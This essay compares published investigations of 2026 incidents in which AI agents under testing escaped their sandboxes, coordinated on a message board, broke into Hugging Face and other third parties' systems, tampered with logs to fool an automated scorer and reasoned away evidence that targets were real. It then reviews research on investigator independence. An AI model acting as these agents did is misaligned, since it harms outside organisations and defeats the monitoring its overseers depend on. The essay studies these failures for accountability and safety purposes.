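OpenAI and METR each published a report on the breach on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and METR's is 91. The three outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was working for METR under contract. OpenAI drew partly on their investigation in its own report, but METR did not see that report before publication and had no mandate to check its claims.

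| | OpenAI's report | METR's report |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Company staff, with outside lawyers and CrowdStrike | Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research |
| Time on site | OpenAI's own premises, from 19 July | Six days over three visits, from 29 July to 16 August |
| Period covered | April to late July | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the data from 7 July onwards |
| Questions allowed | OpenAI's choice: what happened, why safeguards failed, how training contributed, what to change | Which models took part, their instructions, what they did, their reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test contributed |
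| Questions excluded | A full review of how staff handled the warnings, which OpenAI is doing separately | Safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, causes in training, any wider pattern, OpenAI's investigation and its remedies |
| Data | OpenAI's own systems, including millions of records of models in training and testing | About 1,300 agent transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, all supplied by OpenAI |
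| Interviews | Not described | Nine OpenAI researchers |
| Payment | OpenAI engaged its own advisers | No fee, but about $400,000 of free model use |
| Redaction right | OpenAI controlled the whole text | OpenAI could remove any non-public information, apart from the general scope and terms |

CrowdStrike's part in the investigation is hard to assess. OpenAI wrote that it hired the firm both to validate key findings and to assist its outside lawyers. American companies often hire experts through lawyers because this can help keep the experts' work out of later lawsuits. OpenAI did not specify which findings CrowdStrike had checked, so a reader can't give any particular finding more weight because of CrowdStrike's review.

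The day before METR reached agreement with OpenAI, it published a list of questions for outsiders to answer after a model violates its developer's intentions. Six of the seven questions in the agreement closely matched questions on that list. The agreement did not cover three others on the list: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in different circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training.

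OpenAI asked for the seventh question, which was whether the test itself had contributed. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can break into software using a specified flaw. Its creators estimate that around 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. METR concluded that impossible tasks had driven agents to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI's figures support this. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI had good reason to ask the question, but it was also the one most likely to produce a comfortable answer for OpenAI, because it directed attention to a flawed test.

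### What OpenAI disclosed about its own warnings

OpenAI's most valuable disclosure was what had happened before the breach. In May, agents in training began leaving one another notes in Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI let them use. By 26 May, agents had used Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, OpenAI says, an internal team noticed an agent using this message board and some of the forbidden internet access.

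On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity caused an Artifactory outage, and responders found signs of an intrusion with administrator-level control. OpenAI rebuilt the system, tightened its settings and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents regained internet access the next day, and on 11 July they got into Hugging Face's servers.

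OpenAI could have kept much of this damaging history private, but it left part of it unexplained. It wrote that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not then appreciate the existence or significance of the message board, but not why, even though its own responders had identified the board more than a week earlier. OpenAI also described the breach as the product of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", which is hard to reconcile with two months of similar behaviour.

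METR did not check this part of the account. The June alarm and the July outage fell within the dates OpenAI had set for METR, but METR could ask only about the agents. It requested interviews with researchers investigating the breach, and asked them about the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had assembled the data. METR reported no interviews with the staff who had decided to let the tests continue.

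OpenAI also traced the behaviour to training, another subject outside METR's terms. During training, models sometimes found ways to copy hidden answers or use systems they weren't meant to touch. The automated grading rewarded them for it, so they did it more. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised probing had increased over training runs that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the breach. This finding counts against the company because it shows that part of the cause was OpenAI's own training methods, not just a badly designed test.

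Its findings on safeguards were more flattering. The models in the breach lacked the protections that customers' versions have. When OpenAI later tested models with its normal instructions and software, their tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also said its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

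Both claims may well be true. METR, which had no mandate to assess the safeguards, thought the usual cybersecurity filters would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions. But OpenAI expanded its monitoring after it knew what the attack looked like, so the monitoring ought to catch that attack. Only OpenAI has tested the expanded monitoring so far, and a better test would be whether it catches the next unfamiliar failure.

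### What METR found in the transcripts

METR gave a much clearer picture than OpenAI of what the agents did together. It counted roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI described the same events at length and gave far more detail about the affected systems, but it did not give a total number of agents.

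The agents were also more organised than a reader of OpenAI's report would realise. One sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed on parts of the work. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of completing their task but would give the group information. METR estimated that more than 90% of the agents already active on the board when the attack began soon joined it. Agents often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. METR searched for any that had thought of alerting a human and found between three and six that had briefly considered it, but none that did it.

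The two reports differ over what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote that they were trying to find or steal the solutions to their tasks. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it. The agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers, but wrongly believed the scorer would reject answers obtained in an unintended way.

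The agents' motive affects the remedy. If they were after solutions, a developer could reduce the danger by keeping solutions off the internet, but agents that wanted to understand the scorer would still have had a reason to attack. METR did find some agents looking for solutions, so the accounts differ partly in emphasis. I find METR's more convincing because METR followed the agents' reasoning over several days and explained why stolen answers would have been of limited use.

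Neither report answers some of the questions that Hugging Face might ask first:

- who approved the restart of the tests on 7 July, and what they knew about the June alarm
- why the internal team's observations in May did not lead OpenAI to stop the behaviour
- whether the agents would have done something more harmful if it had helped with their tasks
- whether anyone outside OpenAI thinks that its remedies are adequate

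OpenAI wrote that its internal Safety Advisory Group and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board had a role in reviewing the investigation and the remedies. OpenAI's report does not include either body's conclusions. The board committee would be well placed to ask about the restart.

### How METR's account changed as it got more data

METR originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI. OpenAI first gave it about 80 transcripts and 150,000 message-board entries. When METR asked for more, OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and all 1.2 million board entries, but the full set of entries arrived late on the last day. In the draft it submitted on 1 August, METR warned that it couldn't draw confident conclusions.

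Two days later METR proposed a broader set of data that would let it confirm it had seen all the relevant activity. It offered to publish without this data as long as it could describe the gaps. OpenAI said it accepted because reconstructing the complete record would take substantially longer. It also invited METR's team back to ask how staff had put the existing data together.

On the second visit, METR picked random messages from the board and searched its transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could match only three of them to agents in its transcripts. OpenAI repeated this check with a much larger sample and estimated that METR's transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

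If METR had stopped there, it would have published an account that missed about 70% of the activity. It would also have relied on transcripts that OpenAI's staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and even an honest search can miss what the searchers don't know to look for.

OpenAI then invited METR back for a third visit and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. This time the selection rule was clear. The set contained the ExploitGym transcripts in which an agent had used the main board during the week of the attack. METR repeated its check on 100 random messages and matched 99 of them, at least tentatively, to agents in its data. Because some transcripts had gaps, it estimated that it now had slightly more than 90% of the board's activity.

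The extra transcripts added detail and corrected a mistake. METR had noticed the word "PHASEONE" all over the board and taken it to mean a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent, usually the one handing out hundreds of assignments. The third visit also revealed that some agents had tampered with records of their own actions, apparently to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

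OpenAI behaved well. It confirmed that its first data was inadequate and then provided better data, even though its own investigation of the breach was still under way. METR's method of checking for completeness is also worth copying, since an investigator can use it without access to the company's servers. But the method can only reveal that data is missing. METR had no power to make OpenAI supply it, and a less cooperative developer could have ended the visits after the team's first draft.

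### Was METR's investigation independent?

Critics objected that no other industry would call METR's report independent. OpenAI could have withdrawn from the arrangement at any time. After the next incident, it could also refuse METR access, stop providing free use of its models, or invite nobody. They argued that an investigator who depends on a company to invite it back can't be fully free to criticise that company.

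METR admitted that worries about future invitations to outsiders had affected its judgment calls. It did not say which passages were affected, so readers can't tell whether it softened a word or left out a paragraph.

OpenAI commented on drafts of METR's report four times between 2 and 24 August. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, limited the public version to 30 verbatim passages, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model had been trained and used. Its feedback went beyond confidentiality, and METR changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response. Some of those changes may have made the report more accurate, since OpenAI's staff knew the systems better, but readers have no earlier draft to compare it with.

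The replies to the critics are strongest on money. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to mid-August. It would survive without free use of OpenAI's models, which it used for the investigation anyway.

METR's dependence on OpenAI's permission was more serious. OpenAI's cybersecurity filters interfered with METR's analysis until OpenAI let the team use a version of the model without them. OpenAI also raised the limit on how quickly METR could process text, from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. METR could not otherwise have read so much in six days. It also needed OpenAI's permission to see the transcripts at all, which no donor could have bought.

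METR can also reply that a stricter standard would have produced no outside report. It thought OpenAI had set an excellent precedent. Without METR, the public would not know how many agents took part and would probably have accepted OpenAI's account of their motive. METR also reported much that was unflattering to OpenAI's models.

METR's frankness about the agents gives little indication of how it would have treated the company. Its terms limited it to examining the models' behaviour, where OpenAI had already admitted that something had gone badly wrong. Pressure to be lenient would matter more in judging the managers who resumed the tests, and METR wasn't allowed to examine their decision.

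METR's commissioned outside review was good, but METR was in a weaker position than Walker and Knight, who could tell Parliament which of their suggestions on the RBS report the regulator had ignored. METR could disclose that OpenAI had removed something, but it negotiated with OpenAI over how to describe what was missing.

### Anthropic's first explanation and its correction

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 test runs and stopped all its cybersecurity tests, and by 24 July it had found three incidents. The two victims it had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. In the most serious case by impact, a model gained access to several hundred rows of a company's production data. In another, the model Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

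In its review of 30 July, Anthropic explained the incidents mainly as an operational failure. It had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, when they did. The models therefore treated real targets as part of a simulation, which Anthropic called arguably reasonable. A blameless post-mortem similarly presumes that people acted sensibly on what they knew, although Anthropic didn't connect its explanation of the incidents with its own blameless approach.

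Anthropic also contrasted its incidents with OpenAI's. It said that it had found its own through a search, that its models had gone through an open connection instead of breaking out, that the failure was closer to an operational one, and that its newest model had stopped when it realised the target was real. Anthropic cautioned that three incidents were too few to show that newer models behaved better.

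Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) corrected the number of incidents and the explanation. The July search had relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff found these in August while assembling transcripts for METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems. The earliest incident Anthropic had previously reported was from April.

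METR's planned investigation thus helped to expose an incident before METR had published anything about it. A plausible reason is that staff who prepare records for an outsider have to decide whether the set is complete, while staff who search for their own purposes can stop when they have enough to report. One case can't prove that this happens regularly, and Anthropic might have found the transcripts later without METR, as it went on to search about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and that review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

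More importantly, Anthropic changed its explanation. In July, it had taken its models' written reasoning largely at face value. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

To test this, researchers restarted a model partway through an incident and changed the evidence it saw. Making the internet look more real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge that it might cause harm, but did not meaningfully change its behaviour. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident without the rest of the record, those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. This suggests that the evidence was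 clear enough, and that the model's reasoning during the task had distorted it.

The same method undermined one of July's more reassuring findings, that Anthropic's newest model had stopped attacking of its own accord. When researchers reran the incident, the model carried on attacking most of the time. Anthropic now thinks the model's good behaviour in July's account may have been luck. Two of the four contrasts Anthropic had drawn with OpenAI had therefore weakened considerably within six weeks.

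| | Review of 30 July | Review of 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Three | Four |
| Records searched | 141,006 test runs | About 481 million transcripts |
| Main explanation | Closer to an operational failure | Biased reasoning and recklessness in the models, made possible by the open connection |
| Why Mythos 5 continued | It believed that it was in a simulation | It discounted strong evidence that its surroundings were real |
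| The newest model's decision to stop | An encouraging sign | Possibly luck |

The September review is good evidence that a developer can correct itself against its own interest. Anthropic reported that one of its new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. It attributed the weaknesses of the July account to its rush to disclose the incidents. That is a fair defence, because the victims needed to know at once, whether or not Anthropic understood the causes.

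But a company can disclose an intrusion quickly without confidently explaining it. The July explanation also suited Anthropic, because a faulty connection is easier to fix than a model that explains away warnings. I don't think this shows bad faith. People who have worked on a model for months may first think of the explanation in which it behaved reasonably, which is one of the better reasons to give the same transcripts to someone else.

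*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published on 31 August, describes changes the company had already made over the previous month, while the deeper analysis was still under way. A company can seal off a test environment without fully understanding why a model misbehaved, but it needs that understanding to change how it trains its models. In the September review, Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, though it found less of it in its latest models. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

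### When the tester and the developer both investigate

The incident in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lost control of agents it was testing also had two investigations, but both were by organisations involved in it. The model was again Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its usual practice at the time. The practice has since ended.

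AISI published an incident report on 4 August, and AISI and Anthropic released separate analyses of Mythos 5's behaviour on 23 October. AISI (2026) reported that, in the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI wrote that no real-world harm resulted.

AISI and Anthropic each describe the other's analysis as independent, and neither controlled the other. But both had something to defend, since AISI had chosen to connect the test to the internet and Anthropic had trained the model. Their interests differ enough for each to notice if the other shifts the blame, as an airline and an aircraft maker do in an NTSB investigation. An NTSB investigation, however, is led by someone with no stake in the outcome, and this one was not. Two involved organisations can agree about a model's faults without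 either asking whether anyone should have run the test.

### METR's agreement with Anthropic

METR's terms with Anthropic look considerably better than those it had with OpenAI. In July, Anthropic was discussing giving METR all the transcripts and letting it run the models involved. By 9 September the two had signed an agreement covering all four incidents. According to Anthropic, METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the parties can extend it by mutual agreement. Anthropic has said it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

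Access beyond the dates of the incidents is the most useful of these terms because it lets METR look for a wider pattern, which its agreement with OpenAI ruled out. Eight weeks should also leave time to find and fill the kind of gap that nearly spoiled the Hugging Face investigation. Anthropic's summary of the agreement does not mention payment, redaction or whether METR may examine managers' decisions. As summarized, the agreement also lets Anthropic refuse an extension, whatever it intends now.

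The initial eight weeks would have ended in early November if they began when Anthropic announced the agreement. By early December METR did not appear to have published a report on the four incidents. That could mean the work is taking longer than planned, as it did at OpenAI.

METR's other recent work on Anthropic shows how much the terms it works under can vary, even with one company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of an internal Anthropic document for METR without seeing the evidence behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. It made no cuts, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but they expected different terms in future.

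A November study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), had much deeper access. It examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help rival developers. Anthropic did let METR disclose the removal and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

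An investigation of the four incidents should need fewer cuts, because a record of a model attacking the wrong company reveals less about Anthropic's research plans. Anthropic has already published the transcript in which Mythos 5 released its malicious software. Cuts will be harder to avoid if METR finds that the way Anthropic trained the model explains what happened, because developers most want to keep that kind of information from their competitors.

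## What studies show about investigator independence and findings

METR and OpenAI disagreed about why agents had attacked Hugging Face, but they also worked with different data, schedules and terms, so nobody can tell how much of the disagreement came from METR's greater independence. Almost every comparison of real investigations has this problem, because a failure happens once and the insiders and outsiders who examine it rarely work under the same conditions. Researchers in other fields have made fairer comparisons, in a few cases by randomly assigning who would work for whom.

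### An experiment with pollution auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Normally the factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a different system that the regulator agreed to try for two years. Half of the 473 factories in the sample were randomly chosen to switch to it.

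In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random. They paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per factory from a central fund, nearly twice the roughly 24,000 that other factories reported paying. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose figures came closest to the repeat measurements earned a bonus.

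The colleges repeated measurements at a sample of the other factories, which were still under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for one important air pollutant, with most of their figures just below it, but the colleges found that 59% were over the limit. Many auditors had probably never taken the samples, since audits often sold for less than collecting samples cost. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory complied.

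The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. The factories also reduced their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out about it. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the improvement held when the researchers compared each firm's reports under one system with its reports under the other, so the old system's results can't be blamed on a few dishonest firms.

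This is the best available evidence that how an outsider is hired changes what the outsider reports, but it doesn't show that independence alone made the difference. Random assignment and the central fund freed auditors from dependence on the factories, but the repeat visits and the bonus also put them under closer supervision, and the higher fee meant they could afford to do the work.

Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate these effects, and they expected each part to depend on the others. A factory could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the results, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in business if factories chose their auditors, even with checks. The researchers have some evidence from outside the randomised comparison that the bonus helped on its own.

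An independent panel whose work nobody checks would copy only half of the Gujarat reform. Even the full reform didn't end false reporting. Under it, 39% of auditors' readings for the same air pollutant still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of repeat measurements.

Pollution auditors' findings are also easier to check than those of incident investigators. A second team can measure the same chimney and show that the first figure was wrong, but no instrument can measure whether a careless engineer or an unrealistic deadline caused an accident.

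### Experts who believed they had a client

Forensic psychologists and psychiatrists make judgements that are harder to check. In American courts, the prosecution and the defence may each hire an expert to assess how dangerous an offender is. *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) describes studies of real cases in which opposing experts scored the same offenders with the same instruments. The experts' scores tended to favour the side that had hired them.

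Lawyers may have caused this pattern by choosing experts who already agreed with them. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* explains that studies of real cases can't determine this, because they show that experts are biased but not why. Party leaders appointed the financial crisis commissioners, and may likewise have chosen people who already agreed with them.

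In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and their colleagues tested the two explanations with an experiment. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files on two risk-assessment instruments. They falsely told some that they were working for the prosecution and others that they were working for the defence. They assigned the sides at random, so lawyers' choice of experts could not explain any difference in the scores.

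Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defence. The largest gap, for one offender, was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a typical prosecution expert would have scored that offender higher than about 80% of the defence experts. Other gaps were smaller, and the researchers concluded only that some experts had taken their client's side. Murrie told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, that the team was surprised by how easy the effect was to find.

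According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, experts' loyalty to their supposed client affected their results on a checklist of psychopathic traits much more than on a more standardised tool for estimating the risk of reoffending. The checklist is more subjective and leaves a good deal to the clinician's judgement.

Murrie and Boccaccini found in follow-up surveys that the experts knew about this kind of bias in general but often didn't think it affected them. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that public employees expected it among private practitioners, while older and younger experts suspected each other. An investigator who sincerely declares that a client has had no influence may therefore be wrong.

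Later experiments have been less consistent. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) reports an experiment in Germany with 159 people who knew how to assess a witness's credibility. Each participant received a letter and the summary of a phone call from a client, who was either the defence, a lawyer representing the alleged victim, or the court, and then read about an ambiguous case of suspected child sexual abuse.

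Whether participants worked for the defence or for the alleged victim's lawyer made no statistically significant difference to how credible they rated the allegation, but it did affect which evidence they called most compelling. Those working for the defence put more weight on facts that undermined the allegation. The difference was small (0.19 on a scale from −1 to +1) and only just significant.

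Half the participants also used a structured method from intelligence analysis. They listed the relevant evidence and marked whether each piece fitted each of three rival explanations that the researchers had supplied. The method did not significantly change the ratings or the choice of evidence, which weakens the case that a good procedure can make up for a tie to the client.

The German study has several weaknesses. Otzipka and Volbert recruited fewer than their planned minimum of 206 participants, so they may have missed a modest effect on the ratings. More than half of the participants were students, and only ten were certified specialists in legal psychology. The letters from the defence and the alleged victim's lawyer also argued their client's case, so a one-sided briefing might explain the result as well as loyalty would. In practice the two often occur together, because a company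 that invites a reviewer usually gives the first account of what happened. In earlier experiments with such letters, one team produced the bias but another team using the same materials did not.

The results are probably mixed partly because the bias depends on the evidence. Otzipka and Volbert cite research in which the bias appeared mainly in ambiguous cases. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* describes a similar finding and suggests that defence experts judge flawed evidence more harshly because they are looking for problems. If this is right, an investigator's tie to the client will do little harm when it is clear from the logs what happened, and much more when it isn't.

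### Who pays the factory inspector

Large brands hire auditing firms to check whether their suppliers' factories use child labour, lock fire exits or underpay workers. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed 16,795 audits by one of the biggest firms, covering 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory with one another, which ruled out explanations such as well-run factories being more likely to pay for their own audits.

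The average audit found 6.5 violations. Auditors reported 8% fewer when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand did, and 4% fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before. The researchers controlled for the number of earlier audits, so the second difference wasn't just a result of factories improving over time.

These effects are much smaller than the one in Gujarat, perhaps because brands nearly always chose which factories to audit and the same large firm did the work whoever paid. A factory that pays but can't choose the auditor has less influence than one that does both. Similarly, an AI developer that chooses its reviewers but pays them nothing may have more influence than one that pays but can't choose them, though people judging these reviews tend to focus on the fee.

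The auditors' skills mattered about as much as who paid them. Each additional training course completed by a team's best-trained member was associated with about 0.14 more violations found, so four courses made roughly as much difference as having the brand pay. More experienced teams also found more violations, though each additional year of experience added less.

Audit teams that included women reported 6–7% more violations than all-male teams. Short and colleagues suggest that female workers may speak more openly to female auditors, and that mixed teams may prepare more thoroughly. They couldn't identify the mechanism, but the result suggests that a team's membership can affect what witnesses say as well as how the team interprets it.

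The main weakness is that nobody randomly assigned who paid for each audit. Brands usually chose the payer, and the auditing firm's managers said the choice didn't depend on how many violations a factory had. Short and colleagues still can't rule out some unrecorded difference between the audits. They also had no repeat inspections, so they can't tell whether a returning auditor who reports fewer violations has become too friendly with the factory's managers or has learned which apparent violations are harmless.

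### Who pays for the drug trial

Medicine has the largest body of research on paid investigators. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviews studies that compared research paid for by drug and medical device makers with research that had other sponsors. Lundh and colleagues searched for papers up to 2015. The review covers 75 papers, according to Cochrane Primary Care's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*.

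Manufacturers' studies were more likely to find that the product worked. A summary recorded by Altmetric, a service that tracks online mentions of research, gives the difference as 27%, with a plausible range of 17% to 37%. This figure measures how often studies reached a favourable result, not the size of the benefit they found. Nineteen papers examined the size of the benefit, but the reviewers could not combine their results.

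Companies might get better results honestly, by mainly funding trials of products they expect to work. They can also get them by comparing a drug with a weak alternative or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. The review can't fully separate these explanations, but it found that the usual checks on a trial's methods didn't account for the difference. A sponsor may therefore be able to influence the answer without any obvious flaw in the research, perhaps just by choosing the question.

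The same thing can happen in an incident investigation when a company sets narrow terms of reference. A reader who checks only how well the investigators analysed the logs will find nothing wrong.

Six papers in the review also compared studies' results with their conclusions. The two agreed 17% less often in industry-sponsored studies (plausible range 2% to 30%). Readers of an incident report can guard against such a mismatch by comparing the summary with the detailed evidence, if the company hasn't removed it.

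### Police complaints and outside review

Police complaints are closer to incident investigations, because someone has to decide after the event whether a person did wrong. Terrill and Ingram (2015), in *Citizen Complaints Against the Police*, studied 5,563 allegations against officers in eight American cities, covering two years per city between 2004 and 2008. Police departments upheld about 11% of them. The cities handled complaints in five different ways, with varying roles for internal affairs, the police unit that investigates misconduct.

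| Who handled complaints | Cities | Share upheld | Odds of upholding, compared with internal affairs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal affairs alone | Columbus, Fort Wayne | 12%, 10% | |
| Internal affairs or the officer's commanders | Colorado Springs | 10% | No clear difference |
| The same, with citizens reviewing the outcome | St. Petersburg, Knoxville, Charlotte-Mecklenburg | 29%, 14%, 13% | 78% higher |
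| The same, with an independent office receiving complaints | Portland | 2% | 80% lower |
| Internal affairs for minor complaints, an independent office for serious ones | Albuquerque | 16% | No clear difference |

The citizen reviewers in St. Petersburg, Knoxville and Charlotte-Mecklenburg read the police department's decisions or heard appeals, but did not investigate anything themselves. A 78% increase in the odds would raise a complaint's chance of success from 12% to about 20%. Terrill and Ingram suggest that investigators took more care because they knew outsiders would look at the result.

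In Albuquerque, by contrast, an independent office investigated most complaints itself but was no more likely to uphold them than internal affairs. This suggests that handing the work to outsiders is not enough. The result is more consistent with the example of the British regulator's report on Royal Bank of Scotland, which insiders wrote while two outsiders pressed them to improve it.

But eight cities are too few to settle the question. Departments that accept outside review may already take complaints more seriously, which could explain their results. Only one city had an independent investigating office and only one had an independent intake office, so anything unusual about a city could look like an effect of its system. In Portland the intake office decided which complaints to pass on for investigation, and many cases were still pending when the study ended, although the comparison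 of odds excludes those. The researchers also had no measure of how serious each complaint was.

By contrast, Terrill and Ingram report that an earlier national survey found that departments with civilian review boards upheld 6% of complaints about the use of force, compared with 11% in other departments. This may be because cities with more trouble are more likely to set up such boards, or because citizens who trust a board bring weaker complaints to it.

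A higher rate of upheld complaints isn't necessarily more accurate. Officers' own commanders had 39% lower odds of upholding a complaint than internal affairs did. They may have protected people they knew, but Terrill and Ingram point out that the commanders may also have understood the evidence better. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without reviewing the same complaints again.

### What the investigator's method leaves out

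Even a fully independent investigator can miss a cause by not looking for it. Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel argued this in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009), a study of eight accident investigation manuals. Every manual contains an accident model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen. These assumptions guide which facts investigators collect, when they stop and what they count as a cause.

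All eight manuals were based on the assumption that accidents come from a combination of failures and weak defences that investigators can trace back step by step. They generally directed investigators to people, technology, organisation and information. An investigator who follows such a manual will look for something that broke or someone who failed. The manuals were less helpful for accidents that happen without either, when several people's reasonable adjustments combine badly.

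Lundberg and colleagues studied investigation manuals but did not compare teams using different manuals on the same accident. Their argument is plausible, but it doesn't show how many causes investigators miss because of a poor manual. In a later study, they interviewed 22 Swedish investigators and found that many investigations stopped once they reached a cause that somebody could fix with the means available. That is sensible if the aim is a quick repair, but it favours small technical causes over large organisational ones.

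AI investigators bring their own accident models. A security specialist will probably look for the open connection and the stolen password, and a specialist in training models for the behaviour that the grading system rewarded. Both could be entirely independent of the developer and still write quite different reports. Anthropic produced both accounts of its models' intrusions, but the first concentrated on a faulty connection and the second on how the models had reasoned. An outsider with the same training as the insiders might have written much the same first account.

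Studies that compare inside and outside investigations of the same events should help separate these influences, but fair comparisons are hard to make. The four reviews of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse, for example, had different deadlines as well as different sponsors. Hospital investigations are better suited to comparison because hospitals have many similar accidents. In 2018, England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch began taking over hospitals' investigations of certain deaths and severe brain injuries among newborn babies. But simply comparing reports from before and after the change would not separate the effect of the investigators' independence from the effects of their training, methods and available time.

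### Where outsiders and disclosure fall short

Outsiders usually know less than insiders, and the factory audits suggest that knowledge matters a good deal. Knowing less may also make outsiders more dependent on the company, since they must ask for relevant records they can't find themselves. METR could see much less when its transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity than when they covered over 90%, though it was no less independent.

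But insiders' knowledge doesn't always produce more findings. The returning factory auditors knew the building and its managers better than a new team would, yet they reported fewer violations. An investigator probably needs to understand the kind of system that failed without being used to the organisation that runs it. Someone who has trained large models at one company would meet that description when investigating another, though the two companies might be rivals.

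When an investigator has a tie that can't be removed, the usual advice is to disclose it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested the effect of disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They asked volunteers to estimate the value of a jar of coins that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Other volunteers looked more closely and advised them. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was too high.

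Advisers who were paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those who gained from high estimates suggested about $20 when their conflict of interest stayed secret and about $24 when the estimator knew about it. Disclosure made the advice worse, and the estimators didn't discount it enough, so their estimates were less accurate than when the conflict stayed secret.

Advisers may have felt that a warning entitled them to exaggerate, or they may have raised their figures because they expected people to discount them. Neither reason applies fully to a professional investigator, who has a reputation to lose and signs a public report. In other experiments, however, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that people who could turn down a conflict of interest did so more often when they would have to disclose it. Disclosure may therefore work best before an investigation, when a prospective member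 can still give up a shareholding or decline the job.

When investigators disclose a conflict of interest, readers of the published report don't know how to correct for it. This happened when METR admitted that concern about future access had affected its judgment calls.

### Applying the results to AI incidents

Auditors, clinicians and medical researchers do very different work, yet in each group those who worked for an interested party tended to report what suited it. It would be surprising if people who investigate AI companies did not show the same tendency. The percentages from these studies don't apply to AI investigations, though, because none of the people studied was investigating an AI system.

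The forensic experiments also suggest that independence matters more for some parts of an investigation than for others. Two teams with the same logs should agree on how many agents entered a server, regardless of who invited the teams. They are more likely to disagree about whether a model understood that it was attacking a real company, or whether a manager should have stopped a test. The evidence on these questions is ambiguous, and the developer has the most at stake in the answers. A commission that can find only a few people without ties should therefore have them judge motive and responsibility.

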